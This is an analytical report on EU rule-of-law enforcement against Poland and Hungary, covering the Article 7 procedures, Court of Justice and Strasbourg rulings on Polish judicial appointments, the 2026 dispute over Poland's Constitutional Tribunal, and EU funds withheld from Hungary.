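### Poland: closed on a plan

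The Commission made its proposal against Poland on 20 December 2017. Over the previous two years, the ruling Law and Justice party (PiS) had passed more than a dozen laws affecting the courts. Ministers heard the Polish government three times in 2018 and again in 2021 and 2022, without voting. PiS lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took office that December. The new government presented a plan to restore the courts' independence in February 2024. In May the Commission withdrew its proposal, before most of the reforms had become law.

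*Hungary after Orbán* (Maurice 2026), a European Policy Centre brief, calls the closure of the Polish case a warning. The Commission relied on the plan and on some remedial steps PiS itself had taken. But Tusk's coalition could not amend the constitution, and presidents aligned with PiS vetoed its bills. By April 2026 the government had still not carried out the whole plan, and the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that oversees judicial appointments remained unreformed. Maurice says the "clear risk" arguably never went away. He adds that the EU gave up its leverage by ending the case and releasing frozen money at the same time, and that reopening the case against the same Tusk government would be legally possible but politically difficult.

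The Commission's decision to close the Polish case can reasonably be defended. A "clear risk" is a forecast, and a government that wants independent courts is less likely to commit a serious breach than one that is attacking them, even under the same statutes. Keeping the case open would also have penalised Tusk for vetoes he could not override. This defence is weaker where capture has worked, because the old government's appointees stay in office after it leaves. The Commission treated the problem as a bad government, although much of it lay in institutions that the government had already changed.

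### Hungary: nine hearings and no vote

The Parliament opened the Hungarian case on 12 September 2018, on a report by the Dutch MEP Judith Sargentini. It voted 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. Under Article 354 the Parliament needs two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. The yes votes were 69 percent of the total if abstentions were excluded, but under 65 percent if they were included. Hungary sued on this point, and in June 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that abstentions are not votes cast.

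The Council took a year to hold its first hearing on Hungary and had held nine by October 2025. In its 2025 resolution, the European Parliament complained that ministers had not tried to decide whether a risk existed and had sent Hungary no recommendations. A recommendation would have needed the same four-fifths majority as a finding of risk.

Hungary also chaired the Council, the body responsible for judging it under Article 7, for half a year from July 2024. The presidency rotates among the member states, and its holder sets the agenda. JURIST's *European Parliament urges Council to determine whether Hungary has breached* (2024) describes MEPs pressing ministers to settle the case before Hungary's turn began. Ministers instead held a hearing in June 2024 and another eleven months later, which European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* (2025) counts as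 the eighth.

After the ninth hearing, the Danish minister Marie Bjerre reported that Hungary still rejected the concerns and considered the procedure politically motivated, according to Agence Europe's *“Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre*. Two weeks later, the Parliament's civil liberties committee pushed for sanctions, as the European Parliament's *Hungary’s rule of law crisis is deepening, Civil Liberties Committee MEPs warn* reports. MEPs could only ask for sanctions, because the treaty does not let them propose the finding on which sanctions depend.

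### Kelemen's explanation from party politics

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen has argued since 2017 that party politics protects captured governments in the EU. National parties sit in the European Parliament in cross-border groups, which compete for seats and for posts such as the presidency of the Commission. A party that has captured its own country can keep delivering seats to its group, so the group's leaders have a reason to shield it. They risk little by doing so, because few voters in Germany or Spain know which Hungarian party sits with their own. Kelemen compares this with the United States before the civil rights era, when national Democrats tolerated one-party rule in the South because it gave them votes in Congress.

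Fidesz sat with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, while PiS belonged to a smaller one. The Commission moved against Poland two years after PiS took power, but Fidesz governed for eight years before anyone opened an Article 7 case against Hungary, as Kelemen would expect. Another explanation for the gap is that PiS openly broke Poland's constitution, whereas Fidesz had first rewritten Hungary's, which made Fidesz harder to accuse.

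Fidesz's seats were valuable. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the EPP's candidate, was elected Commission president with 383 votes, nine more than she needed. Fidesz and its ally had 13 MEPs and said they had supported her. PiS, which was not in the EPP, said it had too. This suggests that a government under scrutiny can trade its votes without belonging to the candidate's group.

The EPP's protection of Fidesz was never complete. Most of its MEPs voted to open the case in 2018, and the party suspended Fidesz's membership in March 2019. Even so, Maurice dates the end of the protection to 2021, when Fidesz left. The EPP then took a harder line on Hungary. It helped table a critical resolution in April 2024, which passed by 399 votes to 117, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on ongoing hearings under Article 7(1) TEU regarding Hungary* (2024). In November 2025 every EPP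 member of the civil liberties committee backed the new report on Hungary, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs once again condemn breaches in Hungary and inaction of EU Council*. Kelemen's theory predicts this change, but so does the simpler explanation that MEPs reacted because the situation had got worse.

The election of April 2026 provides a better test, because it changed the party ties before any laws changed. Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which defeated Fidesz, belongs to the EPP. Ten days after the vote, the EPP's leader Manfred Weber said he supported first steps towards halting the procedure, according to Statement's *Weber* (2026). He could not have been responding to reforms by the new government, because Magyar had not yet taken office. Weber's stated reason was that the case concerned Orbán's policies and that Magyar had committed himself to change.

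That reason is not absurd, and it resembles the defence of closing the Polish procedure. However, Tusk's party and von der Leyen both belong to the EPP. Separating party loyalty from an honest judgment about risk would require a case involving a reforming government from another political family, and Article 7 has not yet produced one. The timing of Weber's statement still supports Kelemen's view.

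His theory explains the Council's inaction less well, because ministers still had not voted when Orbán was defeated, five years after Fidesz left the EPP. Hugo Brady, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *Brussels poised to step up action on Hungary* (2012), said governments would hesitate to use Article 7 for fear of becoming targets themselves. That fear applies whatever party the accused belongs to, so it can also explain the lack of a vote on Poland. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026) attributes the stalemate to insufficient support among member states. A failed vote would have publicly cleared Orbán, so even governments that wanted a finding had reason not to call a vote unless they were sure of 21 votes. Party protection probably delayed the start of the Hungarian case, and governments' fears of becoming targets and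 of losing a vote probably stalled it after that.

### Did the hearings achieve anything?

The Belgian MEP Sophie Wilmès says that the hearings led to no change in Hungary, where the situation kept getting worse. A defender could reply that the hearings were valuable for the information they produced. Ministers had to answer their peers' questions on subjects that no court was considering, and each hearing gave outsiders a date to work towards. Hungarian campaign groups published recommendations for the procedure in May 2023 and October 2025, the same months in which ministers held hearings on Hungary. The same groups defend Article 7 in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), on the ground that it covers areas the EU's other tools do not or cannot address.

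The Council weakened this case by keeping much of the information to itself. It restricted the circulation of its report on the May 2025 hearing, as the marking on the Council of the EU's *Values of the Union* (2025) indicates. Hungarian voters, who had the most use for an account of their government's answers, could not simply look it up, although the Parliament's public reports covered similar ground. The nine hearings had some value because they kept the subject on the agenda of 26 other governments, but they put little pressure on a government that did not mind the embarrassment.

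### The dispute over closing the Hungarian case

Magyar's government briefed ministers in May 2026, within weeks of taking office, and again on 16 June. Hungarian campaign groups had expected a hearing that day, but the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 16 June 2026* (2026) describes an update on Hungary's plans and mentions no vote. Magyar then announced that he and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had agreed to end the procedure by autumn. Metsola said only that the Parliament was assessing whether it had grounds to do so, and that formal steps remained.

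The Commission could withdraw the proposal against Poland because it had made it. The Parliament made the one against Hungary. The rules on closing a case are unclear, but Maurice argues that MEPs should make that decision, once Hungary has dealt with the concerns they raised in 2018. The Commission had already backed a similar standard after the hearing of May 2025, when Michael McGrath, its member responsible for the rule of law, said the procedure should last until the issues behind it were resolved, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU to maintain Article 7 procedure over Hungary's 'rule of law breaches'* (2025).

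By that standard, the case for closing the Hungarian procedure in 2026 is weak. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners welcomed Magyar's promises in June but called a decision premature, because only practice would show whether new rules worked. They were also uneasy that Tisza had won its own two-thirds majority, and wrote that democratic government cannot depend in the long run on the self-restraint of whoever holds such a majority. Before the Parliament's autumn mission to Budapest, Genovese (2026) reported in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* that the government had neither repealed the law restricting LGBT content for minors nor promised to. Withdrawing the law is on the checklist of Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the Parliament's work on the case.

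The EPP Group said in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's core values. Its vice-chair Tomas Tobé was more careful on 6 November, when he wanted to replace the procedure with monitoring and conceded that nobody can repair years of damage to democratic institutions in a few months, according to infoGyőr's *Az Európai Néppárt a Magyarországgal szembeni, 7. cikk szerinti eljárás lezárását szorgalmazza* (2026). In Tobé's favour, critics of closure tend to overlook that a procedure that never came to a vote in eight years gave the EU little leverage over Orbán. The best argument for keeping it until the main reforms are in force is that it may give the EU more leverage over Magyar, who wants it ended.

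Genovese puts the threshold for closure at 480 of 719 MEPs, two thirds of all members, though absences and abstentions could lower the number if Article 354's rule on votes cast applies. The EPP has 184 members, and the three groups to its right, which have always opposed the procedure, have almost 200. Together they are nearly 100 votes short, so the Socialists and the liberal Renew group will decide the outcome. Sandro Gozi of Renew warned that ending the case without real changes would make it look like "just a political decision".

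In early December 2026 the case was still open. Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026) reports that Fidesz's MEPs said the Parliament would vote on the procedure at its December session and that their group, the Patriots, would move to end it immediately and unconditionally. Ending it would help the government that defeated Fidesz, but the demand fits the party's old claim that the procedure was political blackmail. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 7 December the Socialists were demanding further democratic reforms, and that the question had become linked to talks over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle of posts. Strik expected her report in early 2027.

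### Changing the voting rule

Most reformers want to remove the single-state veto. In September 2023 a group of experts convened by France and Germany proposed letting leaders find a serious breach by a four-fifths majority instead of unanimously. Two accused states could then no longer block findings against each other, since blocking would take six states. The group also wanted deadlines, and automatic sanctions if governments had not acted five years after a proposal. The European Parliament went further that November and asked for the Court of Justice to decide whether a breach exists.

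These changes require a treaty amendment, which every member state has to ratify, including any that expects to be accused next. The EU's unanimity rule can therefore be changed only by unanimity, whereas Hungary's parliament was able to delete its four-fifths clause in 2010 without a four-fifths vote. The proposed majority already applies to the warning stage, where any presidency could have scheduled a vote at any time since 2018. Automatic sanctions or a decision by judges would address governments' reluctance to vote, but a lower threshold alone would still depend on someone calling the vote.

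## Poland's courts before the European judges, 2015 to 2026

Governments do not vote on infringement actions. The European Commission decides whether to bring one and the Court of Justice rules on it, so Hungary's veto could not protect Poland's ruling party from them. Between 2019 and 2025 the Court ruled against Poland in five infringement actions over the independence of Polish judges. The European Court of Human Rights reached similar conclusions in cases brought by individuals and companies.

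### Capture by ordinary statute

In October 2015 PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, which was enough to pass any statute. Amending the constitution takes two thirds of the Sejm's votes, or 307 if every member is present, plus a majority in the Senate. PiS never came close to that, so the constitution remained unchanged, including the article under which the Sejm elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for nine-year terms.

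PiS's opponents gave it an opening shortly before the election, when the outgoing Sejm chose five new Tribunal judges even though two of the seats would not fall vacant until December, after the new Sejm had met. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of them. The new Sejm then elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore those in. In rulings of 3 and 9 December the Tribunal, which still had a majority of judges from before the election, found that the old Sejm had been entitled to fill three of the seats but not the other two. Poles call the three judges PiS installed in the seats the old Sejm had been entitled to fill *dublerzy*, or understudies.

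PiS gained control of the Tribunal's presidency a year later. The meeting to nominate candidates took place on the day it was called, with one judge absent, and eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote. Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges PiS had elected. From then on PiS had little reason to fear that the Tribunal would strike down its laws.

The ruling majority next targeted the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judicial posts. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges without saying who elects them. Judges had elected them until a statute of December 2017 gave the choice to the Sejm and ended the sitting members' terms early. From 2018 onwards, every judicial nomination came from a council whose judicial members the ruling majority had picked.

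Unlike Fidesz, PiS had to leave the constitution and the Tribunal's 2015 rulings in place, so outside judges could check its appointments against Poland's own law. This helped a great deal in Strasbourg, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a "tribunal established by law". Under a test from a 2020 Icelandic case, the Strasbourg court first asks whether an appointment manifestly broke domestic rules. The court can also object to an appointment that follows the rules but defeats their purpose, though that is harder to prove.

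PiS also had to take over the judiciary piece by piece, which left thousands of independent judges in their posts. Some sent questions about the reforms to the Court of Justice, and others refused to recognise the new appointees.

### How an infringement action works

The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which the government usually has two months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion that defines the breach and sets a deadline. If the deadline passes without a remedy, the Commission may sue in the Court of Justice, which declares whether the state has broken EU law. The state must comply with the judgment, but in most cases the Commission has to bring a second action to obtain fines. The procedure can take years, during which the government keeps whatever it gained from the breach.

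Interim orders are meant to close that gap. While a case is pending, the court can order a state to suspend a law if the complaint looks serious and waiting would cause irreparable harm. The treaty does not mention fines for ignoring such an order. The court first claimed the power to impose them in November 2017, when it threatened Poland with a penalty of at least 100,000 euros a day in a dispute over logging in the Białowieża forest.

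The Commission also needed a better rule to enforce than the age-discrimination directive it had used against Hungary. In February 2018, in a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, the European Court of Justice held that Article 19 of the EU treaty obliges member states to keep their courts independent, because it requires them to provide effective legal protection in the fields that EU law covers. Since almost any national court may have to apply EU law, this duty covers nearly the whole judiciary.

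| What the Commission challenged | Interim order | Judgment | What happened in Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retirement of Supreme Court judges | October 2018 | June 2019 | Judges returned before the judgment |
| Different retirement ages for male and female judges | None | November 2019 | Parliament had already changed the rule |
| Disciplinary system for judges | April 2020 | July 2021 | Parliament abolished the disciplinary chamber in 2022 |
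| 2019 law against questioning appointments | July 2021, with fines from November | June 2023 | Partial changes in 2022 |
| The Constitutional Tribunal's rulings and composition | None | December 2025 | Control of the Tribunal still in dispute |

### The Supreme Court judges who went back to work

In 2018 a statute lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and applied it to those already serving. The change affected 27 of the court's 72 judges, including its president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed. Judges could ask the Polish president to let them stay, but the law gave no criteria for his decision and no appeal against it.

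The Commission sent its formal letter on 2 July 2018, the day before the law took effect for serving judges, and sued on 2 October. Seventeen days later the Court of Justice's vice-president ordered Poland to let the judges return on their old terms and to stop appointing replacements. Gersdorf called her colleagues back, and they returned to work within days. In November parliament passed a law reinstating them. Although the judges had been reinstated, the court still ruled in June 2019 that the original law had violated judicial independence. It doubted that the government's real aim was to align the judges' retirement age with everyone else's, since the president could choose which judges to keep.

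The 2018 order worked better than the Hungarian retirement case, where successors held most of the leading posts by the time the dismissed judges could return. The order froze the Warsaw posts before the government could fill them all, and Gersdorf served out her term to April 2020.

The order was also unusually easy to carry out. The judges it protected only had to return to work, and the head of their court supported them. Local elections that October, in which the opposition accused PiS of leading Poland out of the EU, may have given the government another reason to avoid a confrontation. By contrast, later orders required PiS to suspend a body staffed by its own appointees.

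### A million euros a day

PiS added the Disciplinary Chamber to the Supreme Court in 2017 and filled it with nominees of the new judges' council. In November 2019, in response to questions from Polish judges, the Court of Justice explained how to test whether the chamber was independent. Supreme Court judges appointed before the takeover applied the test two weeks later and concluded that the chamber was not a court. In February 2020 the chamber suspended Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge who had asked the Sejm to disclose who had backed the candidates for the council.

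By then PiS had passed the statute of 20 December 2019, which its critics call the "muzzle law". It made questioning another judge's appointment a disciplinary offence, so judges could be punished for applying the test that the Court of Justice had just given them.

In April 2020 the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the power of its Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber over disciplinary cases against judges. The chamber kept lifting judges' immunity from prosecution, which it treated as a separate matter. On 15 July 2021 the European court ruled that the disciplinary system as a whole broke EU law, because the chamber was not independent and judges could be punished for the content of their decisions.

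The fine arose from a case over the muzzle law. The Commission sued on 1 April 2021 and obtained an interim order on 14 July, according to *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the EU's lower court, the General Court. The order required Poland to suspend parts of the law and the chamber's decisions allowing prosecutors to charge or arrest judges. Poland tried to have the order cancelled and failed. On 27 October the vice-president set a penalty of one million euros a day, to run from 3 November until Poland complied or the case ended.

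Poland refused to pay the fines, so the Commission deducted them from EU money it owed the country, a method called offsetting. For example, it took 60 million euros, plus about 270,000 euros in interest, out of farm payments to cover the fines for the 60 days from 30 August to 28 October 2022. The Council of Europe makes no such payments, so it cannot collect the compensation that the Strasbourg court awards in this way.

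In June 2022 parliament passed a law that replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a new one. Poland argued that the fines should stop when the law took effect on 15 July, but the Commission disagreed. In April 2023 the court's vice-president found that Poland had complied to a significant degree but not fully, and halved the penalty. The penalty ended with the final judgment on 5 June 2023.

Poland owed 556.5 million euros in total, at a million for each of the 534 days from 3 November 2021 to 20 April 2023 and half a million for each of the next 45. Polskie Radio (2025) gives the same figure, rounded to 556 million. Many reports give 320 million instead, but that sum includes interest and, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained, covers only the period after 15 July 2022. Poland contested that part of the bill and lost in February 2025. Tusk's government planned to appeal while blaming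 its predecessor for the debt, according to Notes from Poland (2025).

The fine probably does not explain Poland's retreat in 2022. Poland had accumulated 254 million euros in penalties by the time the chamber closed, but the Commission was withholding billions in pandemic recovery money over the same dispute. Courthouse News attributes the concession to the withheld money, and quotes Duda as saying at the time that Poland did not need the dispute. The order did define what Poland had to change, which gave the Commission a more precise condition for releasing the money than it would otherwise have had.

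### Four judgments from Strasbourg

The Strasbourg cases began with Xero Flor, a turf grower that wanted full compensation for damage by wild animals to its fields. It challenged the rules limiting the amount before the Constitutional Tribunal. The panel that rejected its complaint included one of the judges whom the Sejm had elected to seats that were already taken. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court held that, because of that judge's election, the company had not had a hearing before a tribunal established by law. The court relied heavily on the Tribunal's own rulings of December 2015. Poland did not remove the judge, and the Tribunal responded by denying that the convention applied to it, as described below.

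*Reczkowicz*, decided that July, extended the court's scrutiny from the Constitutional Tribunal to the Supreme Court. Joanna Reczkowicz was a barrister whose appeal against a suspension had gone to the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber. The Strasbourg court found that the chamber was not lawfully established either, because its members were chosen by a judges' council that parliament and government could control. Because the reasoning concerned how judges were appointed, it cast doubt on every judge the council had nominated since 2018, and the court soon applied it to two other chambers of the Supreme Court. Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber a year later but did not change the council.

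*Grzęda* concerned the council itself. Jan Grzęda, an administrative judge, lost his seat on it when the 2017 statute cut short his four-year term, and no Polish court could hear his complaint. In March 2022 the Grand Chamber ruled by sixteen votes to one that Poland had denied him access to a court. The ruling built on *Baka*, in which Hungary had dismissed a court president through a constitutional provision. The principle therefore protects a judge's term whether a government ends it by statute or by constitutional amendment, which makes it more useful than the *Xero Flor* reasoning against a supermajority. The judgment did little for Grzęda, whose term would have expired in 2020 anyway. Two months later the Sejm chose the council's next judicial members under the same rules.

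Lech Wałęsa, the former president and leader of the Solidarity movement, brought the fourth case. In 2011 he had won a defamation suit against a man who called him a communist informer. Ten years later the prosecutor general, who was also PiS's justice minister, used an "extraordinary appeal", which could reopen long-settled cases, to have one of the Supreme Court's new chambers overturn the ruling. In November 2023 the Strasbourg court found several violations and issued a pilot judgment, which it uses when one systemic fault causes many pending complaints. It gave Poland a year to fix the appointment of judges and the extraordinary appeal, and later allowed more time. Tusk took office three weeks after the judgment, so his government had to meet the deadline while the sitting president could veto the necessary laws.

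### The Tribunal rejects both courts

PiS's government asked the Constitutional Tribunal to declare that the European judges had no authority over the matter. This allowed the government to present its disobedience of their rulings as a constitutional duty.

| Date | What the Tribunal declared unconstitutional |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2021 | Interim orders by the Court of Justice on how Poland organises its courts |
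| 7 October 2021 | Parts of the EU treaty, if they let Polish judges review the lawfulness of judicial appointments |
| 24 November 2021 | The convention's right to a fair trial, so far as it covers the Tribunal or lets Strasbourg judge the election of its members |
| 10 March 2022 | The same right, so far as it lets Strasbourg or Polish courts assess the appointment of other judges |

The Tribunal issued the first ruling on the day the Court of Justice ordered the muzzle law suspended. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki requested the October ruling. In the November ruling, which responded to *Xero Flor*, the Tribunal decided whether an outside court could examine the Tribunal's membership.

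The rulings had little effect abroad. When Poland cited the first of them to avoid its fines, the General Court of the EU replied briefly that a national constitutional court's objection does not alter the state's duty. Inside Poland, the rulings made the captured court more useful to the government than an abolished one would have been. They threatened judges, because a judge who followed the EU courts in Luxembourg was now defying the country's constitutional court as well as the muzzle law.

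### The Court of Justice's answer

The Commission opened proceedings over the first two rulings in December 2021 and decided to sue in February 2023. Tusk's government later withdrew Poland's defence and accepted every complaint, but the Court of Justice still decided for itself whether a breach existed. It upheld the whole action on 18 December 2025, in case C-448/23.

The Court of Justice explains its findings in *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). The Tribunal had denied Polish judges the power to check whether appointments were lawful and refused to accept the interim orders as binding. Both steps broke Article 19 and the rule that EU law prevails over national law. Poland could not appeal to its constitutional identity, which the EU treaty protects, to escape the Article 2 values, because it had accepted those values when it joined.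 A national court that doubts the EU's powers must put the question to the Court of Justice instead of answering it alone.

Finally, the Court of Justice found that the Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court established by law, because Poland had broken its own basic rules in appointing three judges in December 2015 and the Tribunal's president a year later. The Court had never before made this finding about a member state's constitutional court.

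Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* criticises the Commission for waiting until the Tribunal attacked the primacy of EU law before it challenged the appointments. The judgment came more than four and a half years after *Xero Flor* and ten years after the appointments, longer than a Tribunal judge's nine-year term. The commentary also regrets that the court did not settle whether anyone must still obey the Tribunal's decisions. Since the judgment, that omission has mattered more in Poland than anything the court said about primacy.

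### The sovereignty argument

Notes from Poland (2025) reports that Beata Szydło, PiS's first prime minister after 2015, called the judgment a "usurpation" and said that a few EU judges could not place themselves above Poland's constitutional system. *The War over the Constitutional Tribunal*, by Kida and Romanowski, makes this argument most fully. Romanowski was a deputy justice minister under PiS, and the text is fiercely partisan, but its legal arguments deserve an answer.

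PiS's central argument was that the EU has only the powers its members have given it, and that no treaty article gives it a say over who sits on a national constitutional court. PiS also argued that if the Court of Justice alone can rule on the limits of EU power, nobody can stop it from moving them, and voters who object cannot reverse the change at an election. PiS was not alone in this view. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that a Court of Justice judgment exceeded the EU's powers. The Commission opened a case against Germany but dropped it after receiving assurances.

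Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the court on the case, replied that nobody forces a state to join the EU, but a state that does join must respect the "rules of the game". Having one final interpreter also lets governments rely on one another to keep the bargain, which they could no longer do if 27 constitutional courts could each decide which EU rulings to accept. Member states can overrule the Court of Justice by amending the treaties, and any of them can leave. But the objection is stronger here than the court's defenders usually admit, because an amendment needs the agreement of every member state, so one unhappy state has no realistic way to correct the court short of leaving.

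The argument is much weaker for the three judges. Kida and Romanowski say that the old Sejm's election of judges had lapsed because Duda never swore them in, so the new Sejm could start again. They add that the Tribunal can review laws but cannot annul the election of a judge. But Duda's refusal was the only reason the procedure was unfinished. On their reading, a president could cancel any election to the Tribunal by refusing to swear in the judge until parliament had a new majority. The Tribunal had also ruled that the legal basis for filling those three seats was valid, which left no vacancies for the new Sejm to fill.

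The Court of Justice therefore held Poland to a rule in the Polish constitution, as Polish judges had read it before the takeover, rather than imposing a foreign design for a constitutional court. This answers much of the sovereignty objection, but it also limits the judgment as a precedent. If PiS had been able to amend the constitution to create three extra seats, the court would have had no broken domestic rule to cite. It would have had to rely directly on the Union's values, which it did for the first time in another case four months later.

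### What Poland has and has not repaired since 2023

Tusk's coalition has a majority in the Sejm but not the three fifths it needs to override a presidential veto. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that the Tribunal was no longer performing its constitutional role, and the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. Parliament also passed a bill to rebuild the Tribunal. President Duda referred the bill to the Tribunal, which found it unconstitutional, as Wojciech Sadurski recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025).

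Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also backed, succeeded Duda in August 2025. On 19 February 2026 he vetoed a bill that would have let all of Poland's judges elect the judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary, as PAP's *Polish president vetoes amendment to judiciary council law* reports. He announced a rival bill the same day. Notes from Poland (2026) counted 27 vetoes in his first six and a half months.

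The coalition got round this veto by using PiS's statute. Assemblies of judges across the country voted on candidates, and on 15 May 2026 the Sejm elected 15 new members of the council. Thirteen were nominees of the governing parties and two came from the opposition, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). In its first hundred days the new council withdrew seven of its predecessor's applications to the Constitutional Tribunal and dropped 13 appeals against disciplinary rulings in favour of judges, some of whom had, like Juszczyszyn, criticised the reforms. Bodnar (2026), who was Tusk's first justice minister and so is not a neutral observer, says in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* that the election may be a milestone. The statute still gives the choice to the Sejm, so a future majority could ignore the judges' votes.

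Changes at the Tribunal have gone less smoothly. In March 2026 the Sejm began filling its vacancies, and by September it had elected eight judges, a majority of the 15. President Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, citing their qualifications or the way the Sejm had chosen them. The five took their oaths before a notary and sent the documents to his office. Under the constitution the Sejm elects the judges, and the government regards the president's role as ceremonial. PiS and Nawrocki answer that judges do not take office until they have sworn the oath in front of him.

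On 30 October the eight judges took over the Tribunal's building. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, announced that she had suspended the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy. Riot police kept both men and a crowd of protesters outside. Nawrocki went in and clashed physically with Korwin-Piotrowska, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Święczkowski, a former prosecutor close to PiS, called the takeover a coup.

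Four days later the eight held a general assembly, which needs two thirds of the judges, or ten of the full 15. Szczerbiak (2026) explains in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?* that the new leadership left out the two suspended men and the last remaining understudy, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight. The meeting's validity thus depended on suspensions that one of the disputed judges had ordered.

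The European Commission agreed with the government that parliament has the right to appoint the Tribunal's judges, according to Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026). On 18 November, Poland's Supreme Court ruled against the government's position. It resolved that only judges who have sworn their oath in the president's presence can issue valid Tribunal rulings, and that such rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. By then the government had withheld 85 rulings from publication. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

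Żurek's reply rests on the reasoning in *Reczkowicz*. Judges nominated by the old council still sit throughout the system, including in the Supreme Court, and no law settles their status or that of their decisions. The European courts ruled that the appointments were defective but left the remedy to Poland. Szczerbiak describes how the government uses these rulings to justify extraordinary measures as "transitional justice", and he warns of a country with two legal orders, in which people accept or reject a court's authority according to their politics.

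In late November the Tribunal's new leadership extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months, which he rejects. On 4 December Korwin-Piotrowska announced plans to reform the Tribunal and clear 1,200 cases, starting with the oldest, according to Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο* (2026). Anyone who loses one of those cases can apply to the Strasbourg court and argue, as Xero Flor did, that the panel included a judge who had not lawfully taken office.

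## Withheld EU money and Hungary, 2022 to 2026

Poland's ruling party made concessions on its disciplinary chamber in 2022, while the Commission was holding back billions of euros in recovery money. That December the EU began withholding money from Hungary as well. According to Maurice, about 18 billion euros was still blocked in April 2026, just before voters removed Viktor Orbán. By then Orbán's government had passed many of the reforms the EU wanted, but it still controlled the institutions it had captured.

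### Three ways to withhold money

In December 2020 the EU adopted its conditionality regulation, which allows it to suspend payments, or commitments to pay later, when a government breaches the rule of law. The breach must affect the EU budget, or seriously risk affecting it, "in a sufficiently direct way", and the measures must be proportionate to that effect. A failure to prosecute fraud in EU-funded contracts clearly meets the test. Party A's redrawn electoral map would not, however unfair, because it puts no EU money at risk.

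The Commission hears the government and then proposes measures to the Council, which normally has a month to decide. Approval takes 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The accused state may vote, but blocking the measures takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population between them. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth, so the pact that shielded them from Article 7 sanctions could not block these measures.

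Hungary and Poland therefore fought the regulation. In late 2020 they held up the EU's seven-year budget until the other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for a court ruling before using the new power. They then sued, arguing that the treaty lets the EU punish breaches of its values only through Article 7, and that "the rule of law" is too vague to justify a penalty. On 16 February 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed both cases. It held that the regulation does not duplicate Article 7, because it protects the budget and does not punish breaches of the Article 2 values as such. That reasoning depends on the link to the budget, and because of the same link the regulation does not cover most of constitutional capture.

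Cohesion funds, which pay for things like railways and waterworks in poorer regions, have their own conditions. A state must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it spends them. The Commission approved Hungary's programmes in 2022 but suspended payments over judicial independence, academic freedom, the "child protection" law restricting LGBT content, and the right to asylum (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposes that the Court of Justice annul the…*, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to show a risk to the budget, and it decides without a vote of ministers.

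The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund pays governments for meeting agreed milestones. Hungary's plan had 27 "super milestones" on corruption, public procurement, judicial independence and auditing. Hungary had to meet all of them before it could receive any regular payment.

| Route | What the EU must show | Who decides | Money affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation | A breach that directly threatens the EU budget | Council, by qualified majority | 6.3 billion euros |
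| Cohesion conditions | Failure to respect the Charter | Commission | Nearly 22 billion, including the 6.3 billion |
| Super milestones | An unmet milestone | Commission, after consulting member states' officials; ministers approve the plan itself | 10.4 billion after the plan's 2023 enlargement |

The same money can be subject to two of the routes, and the same reform can count towards both. A government that satisfies the Commission on one condition may therefore receive no money until it has met another.

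### How 6.3 billion frozen became 4.2 billion restored

The Commission first proposed suspending 65 percent of three cohesion programmes, or about 7.5 billion euros. Hungary offered 17 remedies, including a new anti-corruption body called the Integrity Authority. On 15 December 2022 the Council gave Hungary some credit for these and suspended 55 percent instead. Orbán could not veto the freeze, but he could bargain with his vetoes on other subjects. He had been blocking an 18-billion-euro loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, and he dropped both objections in a settlement that same week.

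| Date | Event | Amount in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Council suspends commitments under the regulation | 6.3 billion frozen |
| 22 December 2022 | Commission approves cohesion programmes but blocks most payments | Nearly 22 billion restricted |
| 13 December 2023 | Commission accepts Hungary's judicial reforms | 10.2 billion released |
| End of 2024 | First suspended commitments lapse | About 1 billion lost |
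| End of 2025 | More commitments lapse | About 1 billion lost |
| 13 October 2026 | Council lifts the measures | 4.2 billion restored |
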